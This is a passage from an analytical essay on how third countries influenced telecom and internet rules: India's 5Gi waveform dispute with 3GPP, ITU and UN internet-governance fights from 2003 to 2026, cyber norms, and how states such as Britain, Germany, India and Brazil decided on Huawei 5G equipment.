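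As part of a compromise, 3GPP (2021) announced in December 2021 that it had endorsed two changes to Release 17 that clarified the specification of pi/2-BPSK. In return, TSDSI promised to send the ITU no further updates of 5Gi and to work with the merged 3GPP specifications in India. The changes took effect at 3GPP's next plenary meeting. TSDSI (2022) announced the formal merger on 29 April and described it as the first time that global wireless standards had included key innovations by Indian organizations.

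That description of the merger is generous, since the waveform had been in Release 15 for years. Neither organization announced that phone makers would have to support it. India gave up its separate standard and seems to have gained in return a clearer description of the filter and a public acknowledgement of its needs.

### Do networks use it?

Third countries have hardly managed to get their needs into technical standards so far. Pitaval (2025) writes in *Repeated-and-Offset QPSK for Low-PAPR DFT-s-OFDM in Satellite Communications* that shaped pi/2-BPSK "has not been widely adopted in practical deployments". Pitaval works for the Chinese company Huawei and cites an August 2025 document from the American company Qualcomm, so companies from both of today's rival powers agree on this.

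Pitaval gives technical reasons. In Release 15 the pilot signals, which a receiver uses to measure the radio channel, still had high peaks, so phones had to reduce their power anyway. 3GPP fixed this in Release 16. The specification also leaves the filter to the phone maker, so the exact shape of the signal is unknown at the mast, and cautious makers do not use the full benefit. 5G phones are allowed to use the waveform only at the lowest data rates.

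Engineers are still developing the waveform, and Release 20 extends it from about 0.3 to nearly 0.9 bits per use of the channel. Part of the interest comes from satellites, which low-power phones must also reach over long distances. Rural India may therefore eventually benefit from work companies are doing for other customers.

Karandikar concedes that India came late to 5G and argues that it needs a more concerted effort for 6G. India's government published a 6G strategy, the Bharat 6G Vision, in March 2023. The 6G framework that the ITU adopted later that year lists "ubiquitous connectivity" as one of six uses, which suits India's aims but does not require any particular distance between masts. India succeeded in 2017 by turning an aim of this kind into a test with a numerical requirement.

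### Market, exit and engineering

A large market gave a government the most bargaining power when it could choose between sellers. Brazil's ministers made one decision for the whole country, and the seller with the fewest foreign customers offered the most to win it. India's market is far larger, but its operators' suppliers all built to the same specification. No rival supplier was ready to offer better terms for 5Gi, and the operators did not want it to succeed. DoCoMo was in an intermediate position, because it could strengthen W-CDMA by committing early but could not avoid Qualcomm's patents.

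Whether a threat to leave was credible depended on who would have to carry it out. The French state controlled broadcasting and French manufacturers profited from a separate system, so everyone in Vienna and Oslo could believe that France would use its own. India's government would have had to force 5Gi on operators who said publicly that it would raise phone prices. 3GPP's members could see this and offered a change that was easy for them to make, which India accepted.

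The order of events shows that engineering contributed a great deal. Indian engineers presented their waveform to 3GPP in January 2017, with results from amplifier models, and 3GPP included it in Release 15 before 5Gi existed. The later threat of a separate standard added much less. Brazil's engineers also had a working technology to offer, since MPEG-4 was already available when Japan agreed to the change. SECAM IV, which had political backing from both sides of the Cold War divide but no field tests, received three votes.

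Good engineering got these countries' needs into the standards, as the view that third countries can supply solutions predicts. But it did not get the Indian feature into use, because operators decide what to ask of their suppliers, and India's operators had asked for cheap phones that work everywhere.

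## Do majority votes bind those who run the networks? Internet governance, 2003–2026

The ITU approved India's 5G standard, but India's operators declined to use it. Votes about the internet have the same problem on a larger scale. Governments have argued since 2003 over who should make the internet's rules. Third countries hold most of the votes, but companies, universities and non-profit bodies run most of the networks, and an international conference has little power over them.

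### Two ideas of who should decide

To open a website, a computer looks up its name in the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. The root zone, a file at the top of the system, lists who runs each ending, such as .org or .br. ICANN, a non-profit body in California, coordinates the root. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a loose network of engineers that anyone may join, writes the main technical protocols. Under this arrangement, called *multistakeholder governance*, governments, companies, engineers and civil society share rule-making. Within ICANN, governments sit on a committee that only advises the board.

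The United States and its allies defend this arrangement. They argue that engineers and companies react to new technology faster than diplomats can, and that government control would help states that want to censor. They also have commercial reasons, and American negotiators have cited the growth of Google and Cisco as proof of the benefits of an open internet.

China and Russia want governments to set internet policy through the UN and the ITU. As Hulvey (2022) explains in *Cyber Sovereignty*, China argued that each state should have one vote, while companies and civil society should only advise. The Chinese government had seen protesters organize through Twitter and Facebook during the Arab uprisings. It also distrusted ICANN, which worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce until 2016, and feared that the US government could exploit its position to gather intelligence or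 cut connections.

Network operators share ICANN's root zone mainly because it keeps their networks compatible. No law makes an operator in Kenya use it, but if the operator used a different root, its customers might lose contact with part of the internet. A UN vote can't change this arrangement unless it leads most operators to switch together. Governments can control networks on their own territory without a vote, as China's filtering of foreign websites shows.

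### The Tunis compromise, 2005

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted an intergovernmental body to supervise the domain name system. Governments could not agree in Geneva, so they asked the UN secretary-general to appoint a working group, chaired by Nitin Desai, an Indian economist and former UN official. In July 2005 the group recommended a discussion forum and offered four models of supervision, one of which largely kept the existing arrangements.

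That September the European Union, until then close to the American position, proposed that governments jointly set the principles for names and addresses. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, wrote to the British foreign secretary, whose country held the EU presidency, asking the Europeans to reconsider.

Delegates reached a compromise on the eve of the Tunis summit, in a committee chaired by the Pakistani diplomat Masood Khan. ICANN kept its role and its contract with the US government. In return, governments created the Internet Governance Forum, an open annual meeting for discussing internet policy, with no power to make decisions. They also promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments, without saying which body would organize it.

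The forum probably would not exist without pressure from other governments, because the United States was content with the existing arrangement. The EU's change of position may have mattered more than the older demands, since Washington could not accuse its own allies of wanting censorship. But the text gave the forum no oversight power, so Washington gave up very little. The summit also helped governments in a way that did not depend on who controlled the root. David Souter, who later advised on the UN's 2025 review of the summit, writes in APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society* that many governments, especially in the global South, have found its framework valuable in organizing their own digital policies.

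### Dubai, 2012

In December 2012 the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on telecommunications traffic between countries, last negotiated in 1988. Member states submitted 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012). Delegates expected to discuss subjects such as mobile roaming prices. But a group that included Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and Algeria wanted the treaty to strengthen governments' authority over networks. China and the Arab states also wanted an article on spam. The United States wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty.

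The sharpest dispute, which Hulvey followed through the ITU's records, was over the preamble. The American delegation proposed that states apply the treaty in a way that respected their human rights obligations. China objected that this listed only the duties of states and ignored their rights, such as a right to development. The African states then proposed recognizing "the right of access of all Member States to international telecommunication networks and services". Botswana explained that a government could not offer its citizens online schooling or health care unless the country itself had access. Sweden replied that human rights belong to people, not states.

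ITU members normally decide by consensus, but Iran and others pressed for a vote. The conference adopted a shortened version of the African sentence by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, then announced that the United States could not sign the treaty. In the end 89 states signed and 55 publicly opposed it.

The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, said a clear majority of members had signed. The signatories made up 62 per cent of the 144 states that took a side, but only 46 per cent of the ITU's 193 members at the time.

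### What the majority obtained

The signatories got articles on network security and spam, a duty to promote clear information about roaming prices, and a sentence on access. The treaty never uses the word "internet". A separate, non-binding resolution does, and New America's *Visualizing Swing States in the Global Internet Governance Debate* (2014) describes a great deal of confusion over the resolution's late-night adoption.

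The new regulations took effect in 2015, but only for states that had accepted them. The others stayed under the 1988 rules, even in their dealings with the signatories. The treaty gave the ITU no control over names, addresses or protocols. Governments could already fight spam at home, and they gained no new means of stopping spam from the United States.

Drezner would have predicted most of what happened in Dubai. A majority outvoted a leading power, which stayed out of the agreement and carried on as before. The African states did get their own wording into the text, so third countries changed a rule without changing the conduct of the power that opposed it.

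### Which states signed, and why

Hulvey used the Dubai signatures to test how China wins support. Hulvey argues that China presented a technical treaty as a question of sovereignty, which nearly every government values, while the United States presented it as a question of freedom and markets. If so, states that favour a strong role for government should have been the most likely to sign.

To measure this preference, Hulvey calculated how far each state's voting record in the UN General Assembly was from that of the United States. Hulvey then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to relate this distance to whether the state signed. The regression controlled for factors including exports to China, Chinese digital projects, defence agreements with the United States, requests to Google for data on suspects, income per head and internet use.

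A state with Azerbaijan's voting record, which was far from the American one, had a 99 per cent probability of signing with other factors at their averages. For a state like Denmark the probability was 5 per cent, with a wide uncertainty range of 0 to 63 per cent. Membership of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, also made signing much more likely. Hulvey found little sign that dependence on Chinese trade or American defence ties affected whether states signed.

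Countries with more Chinese digital projects were more likely to sign. But some of those projects probably came after the vote, because China launched its Belt and Road Initiative, the investment programme behind many such projects, only in 2013. Good relations with China might also explain both the projects and the signatures.

Hulvey also divided the states into thirds by their voting distance from the United States. The counts cover 142 of the 144 states.

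| Group | Signed | Opposed | Share that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statist, farthest from the United States | 47 | 2 | 96 per cent |
| Independent, in the middle | 35 | 9 | 80 per cent |
| Liberal, closest to the United States | 7 | 42 | 14 per cent |

Hulvey concludes that the independent states, such as Rwanda and Ethiopia, gave China its winning coalition. But the treaty's supporters would have led by 54 to 44 without the 44 independent states. They needed only 18 of those states to sign to keep their lead, even if the other 26 did not.

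The measure also puts Russia among the liberal states, although Russia was one of the governments pressing hardest for change in Dubai. The study cannot show that China's arguments persuaded anyone, because every delegation heard the same speeches and there is no comparison group. Many developing countries had complained about unequal access long before the conference, and might have signed regardless of what China said. The study does show that a state's earlier UN votes predicted its choice better than its trade or its defence agreements did.

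In *Tipping the Scale*, Maurer and Morgus (2014) asked which states might change their minds. They defined a swing state as one with a mixed political orientation and enough resources to affect an international process. Tran later adapted this idea for AI.

They started with the UN's 193 members and kept the 144 that had taken a position in Dubai. They then removed states whose positions seemed settled, with six exceptions. These were opponents of the treaty that belonged to the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) or the Freedom Online Coalition (a group of governments that promote rights on the internet), and supporters that independent rankings classed as authoritarian or not free. They also removed the least developed countries and those with fewer than two million people, which left 54.

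Thirteen of the 54, including India, Kenya and Colombia, had opposed the treaty without belonging to any of the three Western-led groups. Mexico, South Korea, Turkey, Ghana and Tunisia had signed it despite belonging to the OECD or the Freedom Online Coalition. Maurer and Morgus counted all eighteen as swing states and ranked the rest on twelve indicators, such as internet access, the strength of civil society and the size of the technology sector. Twelve countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and South Africa, came in the top fifteen on at least six indicators and completed the list of thirty.

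Seventeen of the thirty swing states on the list signed the treaty in Dubai, where the count was 89 to 55. If all seventeen had refused, the count would have been 72 to 72, so the choice of states seems sensible. But if all thirty had signed, the count would have been 102 to 42, and the United States would still have been outside the treaty with ICANN on its territory. The swing states could decide who had a majority, but the list does not measure whether a majority mattered.

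### Brazil's meeting and the end of American supervision

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that the United States was monitoring communications around the world, including those of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. She condemned the surveillance at the UN that September. Brazil had signed the Dubai treaty and could now have pressed for control by the ITU, but Rousseff instead agreed with ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, to hold a conference in Brazil for governments and everyone else involved in running the internet.

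The NETmundial conference met in São Paulo in April 2014. Representatives of governments, companies, civil society and the technical community took turns speaking at separate microphones. The closing statement endorsed multistakeholder governance, affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, and warned that mass surveillance undermines trust in the internet. It was not binding, and Russia, India and Cuba did not support it.

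Brazil clearly caused the meeting, and its invitation carried weight because it had both been spied on by the United States and signed the treaty in Dubai. The United States accepted the statement, which was close to its own view on everything except surveillance, but did not change its foreign spying as a result. Its main surveillance reform the following year dealt with the telephone records of people in the United States.

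In March 2014, a month before the São Paulo meeting, the US Department of Commerce announced that it would give up its supervision of the domain name system, on the condition that no government-led or intergovernmental organization took over the role. Groups within ICANN spent two years designing new ways for companies, engineers, users and governments to hold its board to account. Republicans in Congress delayed the change, and four American states sued to stop it, but the department's contract with ICANN expired on 30 September 2016.

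It is hard to say how much third countries contributed to the US decision in 2014 to give up its oversight of the domain name system. The US government had planned the handover since 1998, originally within about two years, and in October 2013 the heads of the main technical bodies, including ICANN, called for it to happen faster. Anger over Snowden's revelations and the approaching conference in Brazil probably explain why Washington acted when it did. They don't explain the form of the handover, because the US ruled out the intergovernmental control that many signatories of the Dubai treaty favoured.

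The transfer had little effect on the internet's daily operation, since the department had mainly checked that changes to the root zone followed agreed procedures. ICANN also remains in California, under American law. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026), Fiona Alexander, who managed the transition for the US government, argues that the transfer weakened the accusation that Washington controlled the internet. She is an interested party, but her view fits ICANN's response when Ukraine asked it on 28 February 2022 to remove Russia's domains from the root. ICANN refused two days later, saying it had to stay neutral.

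### A permanent forum, 2025

The Tunis summit gave the Internet Governance Forum a five-year mandate, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the forum permanent as part of its twenty-year review of the summit. Diplomats from Kenya and Albania led the negotiations.

Positions had differed widely on other subjects. Global Partners Digital's *Stakeholder Positions on WSIS20 Elements Paper* (2025) found that some contributors wanted stronger references to human rights frameworks, while others stressed state sovereignty and non-interference. The forum was easier to agree on because it had broad support and no power. Kenya and Albania deserve credit for steering a difficult text to adoption, but there is little evidence that they or any other single country secured the forum's permanent status. That status did not bring money, and the draft had no roadmap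 for funding the forum, according to CADE's *Internet Society outlines priorities and remaining gaps in WSIS+20 Revision 1*.

### Security norms and the states in the middle

Everyone who joins a shared naming system benefits from it, but limiting hacking requires governments to hold back. A government that breaks into foreign power stations or ministries gains an advantage over one that doesn't, and it can often hide its responsibility. The UN has tried to write safety norms for state hacking since 2004, at first through groups of experts from fifteen to twenty-five states. In 2015 a group of twenty, which included the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, one of which asks states not to damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its electricity supply. The next group failed to agree in 2017.

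In December 2018 the General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. Russia's resolution, which created a working group open to every UN member, passed by 119 votes to 46. The American resolution, which created another small expert group, passed by 138 votes to 12. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 64 must have voted for both. These "middle ground" states were hedging, and neither Russia nor the United States could stop the other's process.

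The open group helped countries that had never sat in the small ones. Hulvey reports that experts briefed delegates on the earlier negotiations so that all of them started with the same knowledge. The group finished its work in March 2021 under a Swiss chairman, Jürg Lauber, with a report that every delegation accepted. The American-sponsored group, with a Brazilian chairman, agreed on a report two months later.

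The open group added no new norms to the existing eleven, but its members changed what those norms cover. Its report lists medical facilities among the services that states should not attack. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Japan and Kazakhstan, together with the United States, had proposed protecting health services. The report also refers to infrastructure essential to the general availability of the internet, which the Netherlands had promoted protecting as the internet's "public core". Developing countries obtained a set of principles for helping states build up their defences.

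A second open group met from 2021 to 2025 under Singapore's Burhan Gafoor. It set up a worldwide directory through which officials can reach their counterparts during an incident. Russia wanted a binding treaty, while Western states preferred to carry out the existing norms. The group did not settle this dispute, but it agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which now continues the talks.

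Both rivals accepted these additions from third countries, but did not necessarily follow them. In December 2015, five months after Russia had helped to write the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had penetrated energy, water and transport networks in the United States.

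A neutral country can do less to detect cheating in cyberspace than Sweden or Norway could do to detect nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, and anyone with good instruments can record them. The evidence of a hacking operation is usually on the victim's computers, or held by intelligence agencies and security companies that mostly belong to one bloc or the other. A directory of contacts may stop a misunderstanding from getting worse, but it doesn't make cheating much easier to detect.

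### The road to Doha

The Dubai majority continued its efforts at the ITU's plenipotentiary conferences, which meet every four years to set its priorities. At Busan in 2014, Argentina and other Latin American states proposed a resolution on internet exchanges, the sites where networks pass traffic to each other directly. Local exchanges matter to countries that pay heavily to route traffic abroad. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference Internet Governance Diplomacy on Display* (2014), the sponsors withdrew the resolution in return for strong references to the ITU's work on exchanges in two existing resolutions. The campaign group Access Now found that the conference had not extended the ITU's mandate into ICANN's functions.

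The 2018 conference set up a new expert group on the telecom regulations. ICANN's report on the conference described the group as probably the most significant achievement of the Arab, African and former Soviet regions there. According to a later ITU report, the group met six times between 2019 and 2022 under a Zambian chairman, Lwando Bbuku. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* recounts that some of the states that had refused to sign in Dubai hoped the 2022 conference would end the group's work, but members agreed to reconvene it, which gave the Dubai majority further talks on the treaty ten years after the vote.

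The next conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society, a non-profit that defends the multistakeholder model, opposed any new treaty conference, which it thought would revive the split of 2012. It also opposed moving internet standards or addressing into the ITU, and rules that would make online services pay network operators for carrying their traffic.

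Governments had submitted proposals on several of these subjects:

- African states filed an amendment on 7 November to Resolution 146, which governs the review of the telecom regulations, as CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported.
- China proposed changes to the resolution on governments' role in managing multilingual domain names, according to CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference*.
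- Arab and Asia-Pacific states filed competing amendments on the move to IPv6, the newer and much larger system of internet addresses.
- Some proposals sought to reopen treaty negotiations on the regulations, while others called for the review to end.

CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that 179 of the ITU's 194 members attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, its collected decisions. The ITU's closing announcement does not give the outcome of the proposals on the regulations or on the ITU's role in the internet. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorized users can open them.

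*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities that the ITU has publicized, including submarine cables, affordable access, AI standards and radio frequencies for lunar exploration. Neither the regulations nor internet governance is on the list. A decision to call a new treaty conference would have been the biggest news of the meeting, so the omission suggests that the proposal to reopen negotiations failed. The members may well have continued the review, as they did in 2022, and the revised text of Resolution 146 will confirm whether they did once the ITU publishes it. No public evidence shows whether the narrower proposals about domain names and addresses succeeded.

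Many more states signed in Doha than in Dubai, but this does not show that the old majority had grown. The 2012 document was a disputed treaty, whereas the Doha documents mostly set the ITU's work and budget for the next four years. The conference chairman said members had reached the decisions by consensus.

The elections in Doha showed how little the ITU's members now vote as two camps. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, ran unopposed for a second term as secretary-general. Candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia won the other four senior posts. Estonia's Nele Leosk defeated the incumbent head of the development bureau, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, which left African countries without a senior post. China won seats on the ITU's Council and its radio board, while Russia won neither. Alexander, writing a week before the conference ended, thought the open battles over internet governance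 were fading.

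## Can buyers set terms? Decisions on Chinese 5G equipment

A government can tell network operators on its territory whose equipment they may buy, which a UN majority cannot do. From 2018, Washington and Beijing both cared a great deal about these purchases because the Chinese company Huawei was the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment. A third country with 5G contracts to award therefore had something both rivals wanted.

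### What a supplier could do

A mobile network has two main parts. The *radio access network* consists of the antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The *core* is the set of computers that check who a user is, track where each phone is and route its traffic. Huawei, its smaller Chinese rival ZTE, Ericsson, Samsung and Nokia of Finland all build to the same 3GPP specifications.

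A supplier with hidden access to the network core could see who contacts whom, and from where. The encryption between a phone and the network ends at the base station, so anyone who compromised a base station could also read whatever an app had not encrypted itself. A hostile supplier could disable equipment through one of its frequent software updates. *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe Revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) describes a slower danger. Networks need regular maintenance, usually from the supplier, and a government could threaten to have it withdrawn during a political dispute.

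There is little public evidence that Huawei has done any of this in Europe. In January 2020 the head of France's cybersecurity agency said there was no "smoking gun". Rühlig sees little reason to think Huawei wants to serve political purposes, but argues that the company cannot be fully independent. Article 7 of China's Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to assist intelligence work, and China has no independent court that could protect a company that refused. Huawei replies that its employees own it and that it would resist such pressure.

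A committee of the US House of Representatives called Huawei and ZTE security threats in 2012. In May 2019 President Trump signed an order that in effect shut Huawei out of American 5G networks, and American officials toured the world asking other governments to do the same. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that countries using Huawei might lose access to American intelligence. American officials also worried about China leading an important industry. But no American company made complete radio networks, so the United States was asking its allies to buy from a different foreign supplier.

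### Seventy states

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, tested three explanations for why governments responded so differently. They used news reports to place 70 states from the top third of the world's economies on a four-point scale as of 15 October 2021.

| Score | Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use without apparent restrictions | 18 | Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Hungary |
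| 2 | Open, with future use likely | 23 | Brazil, South Korea, Turkey |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or large operators choosing other suppliers | 23 | Germany, India, Vietnam |
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden |

Three years into the American campaign, 41 of the 70 states were using Huawei or seemed likely to.

One explanation was that states respond to a threat from China by resisting it or giving in. Christie and colleagues tested this with each state's GDP, military spending and distance from Beijing. Another explanation was that states that depend on the United States for protection follow its wishes. The researchers measured this dependence by formal alliance or partnership, the number of American troops in the country and the US share of its arms imports. The last explanation was that trade with either power pulls a state towards that power's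 position.

The analysis used ordered logistic regression, which assumes that each state has an attitude that cannot be observed directly and moves up a category when that attitude crosses a threshold. Larger economies and bigger military spenders were more likely to reject Huawei, while distance from Beijing made no measurable difference. The results were most consistent for dependence on the United States. The table shows predicted probabilities for states at each extreme, with the other measures of dependence held at their averages.

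| Type of state | Full use | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No American alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| American ally or partner | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest American troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most American troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No American arms imports | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest share of American arms imports | 7.5% | 18.1% |

An alliance with the United States halved the probability of full use, but the probability of a full ban was still only 6 per cent. The three countries that hosted the most American troops, Japan, Germany and South Korea, fell into three different categories. Hungary, a NATO member, scored 1, as did the Philippines and Thailand, which are also American treaty allies.

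Of the six trade measures, only the share of imports that came from China had a significant effect. States with a higher share were more willing to accept Huawei. Christie and colleagues conclude that trade matters little, but their test is weak because it covers only 52 states and includes imports, exports and total trade in one model. Total trade is made up of the other two, which makes their effects hard to separate.

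The result for dependence also has problems. Christie and colleagues tested each explanation in a separate model because 70 cases cannot support many variables at once. Many American allies are rich, so the effect of American protection may be partly an effect of wealth. The printed regression table also lists five thresholds, although a four-point scale has only three. It probably reports results for a six-category version of the scale, which would explain why some of its significance levels differ from those in the text.

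Some scores are debatable. By the study's definitions, a 5G security agreement with the United States earns a 3. The Czech Republic and Slovakia received that score, but Poland received a 4 mainly for signing such an agreement. According to the entry for the Netherlands, Huawei had eavesdropped on Dutch phones, but the consultants' report behind that scandal found that Huawei staff could have done so, and the operator said it had never seen evidence that they did. These errors probably don't overturn the main pattern, but the top category has only six states, so moving one matters. Positions also changed soon afterwards. Turkey's Türk Telekom signed a 5G memorandum with Huawei in March 2022, and Canada announced a ban that May.

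The study explains which way a state leaned but does not record what the state asked for or got. The individual decisions are more useful for that.

### Britain's cap and its reversal

Britain had more experience of checking Huawei's equipment than any other Western country. On 28 January 2020 the government classed Huawei as a *high-risk vendor*, a supplier whose equipment a government restricts on security grounds. The label has mostly been applied to Huawei and ZTE. Operators had to keep high-risk vendors out of the network core and away from sensitive sites such as military bases, and limit them to 35 per cent of the radio access network.

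The cap was an attempt to set terms. It kept a third supplier in a market that otherwise had only Ericsson and Nokia, and ensured that no operator depended mainly on Huawei. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had challenged critics of Huawei to name an alternative. Washington objected strongly, and in March, 38 of Johnson's MPs voted for a complete ban.

Britain's cap on Huawei equipment, set in January 2020, lasted less than six months. On 15 May the US Department of Commerce barred chipmakers worldwide from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips without a licence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and that British engineers could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators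 to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected the January and July decisions together to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The American rule gave the British government a technical reason to do what many of its MPs already wanted, and relations with China were also worsening over Hong Kong. No one can say whether the cap would have survived without the rule. But Britain had designed its terms for a particular product, and the United States changed that product without British consent.

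### Germany's long delay

Germany had more to lose from a ban. German carmakers relied heavily on Chinese customers, and in December 2019 the Chinese ambassador, Wu Ken, said there would be consequences if Germany excluded Huawei. The American ambassador, Richard Grenell, threatened to stop sharing intelligence if it did not. Rühlig notes that this threat turned out to be empty, which may have weakened later American warnings.

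A German law of May 2021 let the government forbid critical components from untrustworthy suppliers, but the government took three years to reach a decision. In July 2024 it agreed with the operators that they would remove Chinese components from the 5G core by the end of 2026. They would also replace the Chinese software that manages their radio and transport networks by the end of 2029, but could keep their Chinese antennas and base stations.

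Rühlig calls the deal largely symbolic. The main operators already used other suppliers for their 5G cores, and Rühlig expected the Chinese share of the radio network to stay at about 60 per cent until at least 2028. This is partly because most European operators added 5G to their existing 4G networks instead of building a separate system. The 5G equipment has to work closely with the 4G equipment beside it, so an operator that replaces its Huawei 5G base stations often has to replace the 4G ones too.

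A December 2025 law has since made it easier for Germany's interior ministry to prohibit components, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that Germany will not allow Huawei in its 6G network. Germany's delay protected its car industry and spared operators the expense of replacing equipment, but the country does not seem to have gained anything from Huawei in that time beyond what the company already offered.

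### Hedging in Southeast Asia

Most Southeast Asian governments tried to stay on good terms with both powers. Kuik (2024), in *Southeast Asian Responses to U.S.-China Tech Competition*, finds that all the main states in the region hedged over 5G. Vietnam and, to some extent, Singapore kept China out of their 5G networks while continuing to work with it elsewhere. Indonesia, Malaysia and others hedged less heavily. Kuik attributes the differences mainly to how each ruling elite justifies its hold on power, which determines how it weighs growth against security.

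Vietnam has fought China and disputes parts of the South China Sea with it, but has no alliance with the United States. Its government never announced a ban on Chinese 5G equipment. Viettel, a company owned by the military, developed its own 5G equipment, and other operators turned to Ericsson and Nokia. Singapore's government said it had excluded no supplier. Its largest operators chose Ericsson and Nokia in June 2020, while Huawei won contracts with smaller firms. By presenting these choices as commercial, both governments gave Beijing less to retaliate against.

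The two largest operators in the Philippines launched 5G with a great deal of Huawei equipment, although the country relies on the United States for its defence against China at sea. Indonesia and Thailand also worked with Huawei. Malaysia gave its first national 5G network to Ericsson in July 2021 but later decided to allow a second. The operator building the second network chose Huawei and ZTE in 2025, despite earlier American and European warnings.

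Vietnam has also turned back to Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that a group including Huawei had won a $23 million 5G contract that April, weeks after Washington announced high tariffs on Vietnamese goods, and that ZTE had won contracts for antennas. The contracts are small for a national network, but they show that a buyer can return to a supplier it never formally banned when relations with the other power get worse.

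### What India, Brazil and the Emirates received

India turned against Chinese suppliers after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Himalayas in June 2020 and twenty Indians died. In May 2021 it approved 5G trials with Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and an Indian state laboratory, leaving out Huawei and ZTE. India has never published a ban that names Huawei, but from June 2021 operators could connect new equipment only if it came from a source the government had approved as trusted.

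American benefits came later and were modest. In June 2023 the two governments set up joint groups on advanced telecommunications and welcomed Indian companies into the American programme for replacing Chinese equipment. India had made its decision two years earlier for its own reasons, so these measures were hardly a reward for it. India gained more at home, where it combined the trusted-source rule with subsidies for local manufacturing. In 2025 its state operator launched a 4G network built with Indian equipment. The government wanted a domestic industry and gave it a protected market, though protection can also raise prices.

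Brazil received offers from both sides. Huawei had built most of its 4G network, according to Christie and colleagues, and had run 5G tests with its largest operators. In October 2020 the US Export-Import Bank signed a memorandum on up to $1 billion of financing for Brazil, with 5G among the possible uses. President Jair Bolsonaro's government, which had been hostile to China, endorsed the principles of Washington's anti-Huawei campaign that November. But Brazil needed Chinese ingredients for Covid-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 its communications minister visited Huawei in China and asked for help getting them. Later that month the regulator approved auction rules that let Huawei supply commercial networks.

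Brazil received the vaccine ingredients, but it is hard to show that China sent them in exchange for Huawei's access. China was selling vaccines to many countries, and Brazilian operators had lobbied against an expensive ban anyway. Brazil also required the auction winners to build a separate secure network for the federal government, under conditions that in practice kept Huawei out. That arrangement gave Brazil cheap commercial equipment and a way to answer American concerns about official secrets. It was probably the most successful bargain among these cases, although it does not limit what Huawei can do on the commercial network.

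The United Arab Emirates went ahead with Huawei, which its state-owned operator had chosen for 5G. In January 2021 it had agreed to buy fifty American F-35 fighters as part of a $23 billion package. Washington feared that Chinese equipment near the aircraft could reveal their secrets and wanted it removed. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on the purchase, citing technical requirements, restrictions on how it could use the aircraft, and cost. It had just ordered eighty Rafale fighters from France.

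The Emirates therefore kept Huawei and gave up the F-35, for now. They made the opposite choice in artificial intelligence. The Emirati company G42 said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Removing Huawei from a few data centres cost much less than rebuilding a national phone network would have, and the Emirates wanted American AI more than the F-35.

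### Did buyers get better prices or finance?

A simple example shows where a buyer's bargaining power comes from. Suppose Huawei can build a network for 80, Ericsson for 90 and Nokia for 95, and each will bid as low as its costs. With all three bidding, Huawei wins at just under 90. If the government excludes Huawei, Ericsson wins at just under 95. Exclusion therefore costs the buyer 5 and Huawei 10 in profit. Huawei or Beijing should be willing to pay up to 10 to keep Huawei in, while a buyer without other concerns would want at least 5 from Washington to exclude it. An undecided government can invite offers from both sides, but the offers stop once it commits.

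Washington often found it cheaper to threaten buyers than to pay them. A country that relies on American troops has a lot to lose, which fits the pattern that Christie and colleagues found. The buyers Washington offered money to were mostly outside the main alliances. Ecuador's largest operator, for example, chose Nokia in March 2021 after the United States had offered to help pay off the country's debts to China.

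Buyers could get Chinese finance with much less bargaining. Rühlig cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that two Chinese state banks had lent $30 billion to Huawei's customers. These loans helped Huawei win contracts and were open to many countries, so receiving one is little evidence of a buyer's negotiating skill. Beijing also made threats. A Danish newspaper reported in 2019 that the Chinese ambassador had threatened the leader of the Faroe Islands, which have about 50,000 people, over the choice of a 5G supplier. After Sweden banned Huawei in 2020, Ericsson's share of a large joint tender by Chinese operators fell from about 11 per cent to about 2 per cent.

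Countries that kept their choice of supplier open benefited from better prices and finance. But these came mostly from competition between sellers, and a buyer could get them without changing any rules or making its network safer.

### New security rules

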